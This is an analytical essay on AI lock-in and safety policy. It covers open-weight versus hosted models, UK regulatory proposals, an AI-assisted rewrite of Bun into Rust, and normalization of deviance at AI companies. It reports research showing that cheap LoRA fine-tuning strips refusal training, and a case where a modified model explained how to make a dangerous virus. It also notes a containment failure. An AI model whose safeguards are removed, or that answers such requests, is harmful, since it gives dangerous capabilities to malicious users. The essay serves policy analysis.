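However, a developer can weaken a hosted model as easily as strengthen it. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards for all users in a single change, and customers who preferred the stricter setting had no copy of the earlier version to keep using. Replacing a model also does little to fix weaknesses outside the model. Developers may run the same safety tests on the next model, and it may connect to the same tool servers. The Model Context Protocol still makes authentication optional for those servers.

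The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, gives an economic reason to expect more trouble with AI than with older technologies. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and earns one cent per answer would need 100 billion answers to recover its money, so losing customers to a rival that releases first is very costly. This gives developers a reason to spend less time on safety. These costs also favor a few large companies, so a flaw in one model can affect hospitals, banks and governments at the same time.

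The argument explains why a weak default might appear and do widespread harm, but not why it would last. If three companies serve most of the market, a regulator has to persuade only those three to fix the default.

### Open-weight models

The 2026 edition of the same report warns that developers cannot recall open-weight models, that these models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use the models where nobody is monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

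Safeguards on open-weight AI models can be easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish gave Meta's models further training, using one graphics card and less than $200. Afterwards the largest model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two standard tests, and it kept its general abilities. Those models are now old, but Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that removing safeguards still sometimes takes only minutes. It describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a modified Chinese model how to make a dangerous virus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This showed that the safeguard was gone, though not that the answer would have worked in a laboratory.

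How long a weak version stays in use depends on whom the weakness hurts. Suppose 1,000 companies run an open-weight model that outsiders can easily hijack, and the developer publishes a better one. If half of the remaining users switch each year, 125 companies still run the old model after three years. The number falls slowly, but it keeps falling because hijacking harms the companies themselves. If ten criminals instead use the old model because it answers questions that the new one refuses, all ten will keep it.

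Copies of open-weight models are also hard to find, whereas the developer of a hosted model has a list of its customers. Two US House committees investigated how American companies use Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The committees concluded that such models are widespread in the American economy but that their use is difficult to track.

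Open-weight models can also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards are useful. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a hosted model's safeguards keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for about half a year. An open-weight model becomes less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit, but it may become more dangerous if people build better tools around it.

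The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open-weight models are inherently more dangerous and values the control they give users. A hospital can use that control to improve safety by adding its own safeguards to an open-weight model, testing the result and keeping that exact version, which the developer cannot later loosen. This permanence helps careful users, but the developer makes one release decision for careful and malicious users alike and cannot correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

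One response is to offer people a better starting point. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese models as the global default for open-weight AI. It proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. The institute wants American technology to dominate, but its reasoning about defaults is sound. As with the safer model-file format, new products could start from a better base even if nobody replaced the old copies. The proposal would not stop people from removing the safeguards on purpose, and each American release would be as irreversible as a Chinese one.

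### The UK committee's proposals on irreversible release

Members of the British Parliament have proposed regulating these releases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's protections against AI risks, including "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release". The committee expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption, and warns that systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy.

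The committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, which has no legal powers of its own. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to independent checks, order a pause in risky training or tests, and delay or ban a release. It could also shut down a running service if nobody can control its risks. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give outside evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

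Some of these powers would work much better on hosted models than on open-weight ones. If the regulator orders a developer to suspend a hosted model, people lose access as soon as the developer complies. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but existing copies still work. The regulator would therefore have to act before an open-weight model is published, when it knows least about how people will use it.

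Reassessment has a similar weakness, because someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards has made a material change but is unlikely to report it. Tech Policy Press notes the common objection that testing an open-weight model with its safeguards in place is pointless, because criminals will use a different version. This is a good reason to test the model with its safeguards removed as well. If it is too dangerous without them, the developer should not publish the weights, even if the original version behaves well.

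The regulator would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers, open and closed, are based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could restrict which models British banks or hospitals use, but could not stop a company in China from publishing a model. The committee therefore wants ministers to set out within three months their aims for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, including cooperation on high-risk releases.

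WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will sign an agreement on AI at a summit in November 2027. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Even if the G20 signs an agreement then, open-weight models may already match the cyber capabilities of the best hosted models of late 2026, if they continue to trail hosted models by four to seven months.

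### Cheaper replacements for old code

AI might also make older technology less prone to lock-in. Companies often keep unsafe software because rewriting it would take too long, and AI can now do much of that rewriting.

The best-known example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, which relies on programmers to release the computer's memory correctly. Mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. He writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project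 like his.

In May 2026 he made the change in 11 days, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

1. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. The results went into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files. He then ran it on all 1,448, with as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once.
3. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to look for errors.
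4. The copies fixed the errors that the compiler found, then worked through failures in Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. But some outside evidence supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the Rust version. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool in July and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it, as Sumner's account had led him to expect. This doesn't show how many bugs remain. Willison also quotes the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so".

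Bun was a favorable case because its tests were in a third language and could check the new version as well as the old one. A hospital with a 30-year-old records system and few tests would find it harder to tell whether a translation worked. Sumner also kept Bun's design and left some code in Rust's "unsafe" mode, in which the compiler checks less, though he planned to reduce it later. The rewrite could therefore remove many memory errors but not mistakes in the design.

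Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue in *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) that computing is locked into designs from the 1960s and 1970s, when computers were scarce and malicious attacks almost unknown. Much of the software that controls computers is still written in C and C++, which do little to prevent memory errors, and they consider replacing it all infeasible because so much is in use. They expect AI coding to make the problem worse. Cheaper coding will lead to larger programs with more flaws to exploit. AI can find some of these flaws, but attackers can use it to find them too. People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need when it fails.

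They also object to the usual method of writing code, testing it and fixing whatever goes wrong. A program that reads just ten characters, each with 100 possible values, has 10^20 possible inputs. A million tests would cover one in every 100 trillion of them. Bun's rewrite depended on this method, although the Rust compiler and the reviewing copies provided additional checks.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend writing precise descriptions of what a program should do, so that a computer can check the program against them. AI could help here as well, because a small conventional program can verify a mathematical proof that an AI system wrote. Their warning about lost skills and growing programs is a forecast, and they do not measure either effect.

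Both accounts can be right. AI makes it much cheaper to replace a program that has one owner and good tests. Processor designs, network protocols and the C language are harder to replace because many companies depend on them and, as Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out, no single company would get most of the benefit from improving them. Often the cost of writing code is not the obstacle. A website operator could turn off export ciphers by changing a setting, and cheaper programming would not have altered Boeing's contract with Southwest.

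### Habits that outlast the models

A company can replace its model every few months and still test each one in the same inadequate way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to this, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle *Challenger*.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters had argued against flying in the cold, and managers had overruled them. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely each time, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.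 People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the violation becomes the new norm. People can do this without being reckless, because they sincerely believe they are being safe.

A run of successes can seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose a shortcut in testing causes a serious accident in one release out of 50, on average. The chance of ten releases without an accident is then 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. If managers initially thought the shortcut was equally likely to be harmless or this dangerous, ten clean releases should lower their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous only from 50 to 45 per cent. People may stop worrying long before the tenth release. The record is even less informative if each model is more capable than the last.

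This can hold a weak default in place without any law or need for compatibility. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind it and apply each to AI companies:

| Mechanism | Claim about AI companies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove their case | Writing on AI races |
| False assurance from prior success | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for | Research on the limits of tests, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack |
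| Structural secrecy | Safety concerns may not reach or influence those who decide on releases | Public statements by researchers who resigned |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | The policies, and research on AI governance |

The last claim has the most direct evidence, since anyone can read the policies. But "erosion" implies that independent oversight used to be stronger, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". The FAA supervised Boeing for decades before delegating work to it, whereas AI companies have regulated themselves from the start. Oversight has recently grown in some places. For example, the EU's AI Office gained powers to investigate and fine developers in August 2026.

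The resignations are also observations, though people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of staff. There is less evidence for the claim about production pressure. The companies obviously compete, but the paper cites only four works to show that the burden of proof has shifted onto cautious employees. Three of them were published between 2014 and 2018, too early to describe how today's companies decide on releases.

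The Hugging Face attack fits the theory only partly. It shows that a company's containment measures were weaker than it believed. But OpenAI paused some of its training, whereas NASA kept flying after it found damaged seals. OpenAI also told the UK committee that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is OpenAI's own account, given to lawmakers who were considering whether to regulate it. If it is accurate, people who urged caution could still influence decisions at OpenAI.

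The rest of the case relies on analogy. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organizations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX. They accept that these examples cannot show how often companies with the same habits avoid disaster, because all three ended in one. The 737 MAX is also an imperfect example of people drifting into unsafe practices without noticing. Boeing employees wrote that describing MCAS as a new function might increase the training requirement, which looks more deliberate.

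Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that their contribution is conceptual. They point out that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and accept that the same facts could mean companies are learning under difficult conditions. Their paper gives good reasons to look for normalization in AI companies, but does not establish that it is happening.

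Changes to AI companies' safety policies could show whether the companies are learning or normalizing weak practices. If they are learning, the changes should follow new information about risks, whereas normalization should produce more permissive rules after competitors' moves. The record so far includes an example of each. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February 2026 largely because of competition, while OpenAI began rewriting its framework that August after the Hugging Face attack. A proper test would cover every revision by every major developer. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as new safety information, because a company can describe almost any change as a lesson learned.
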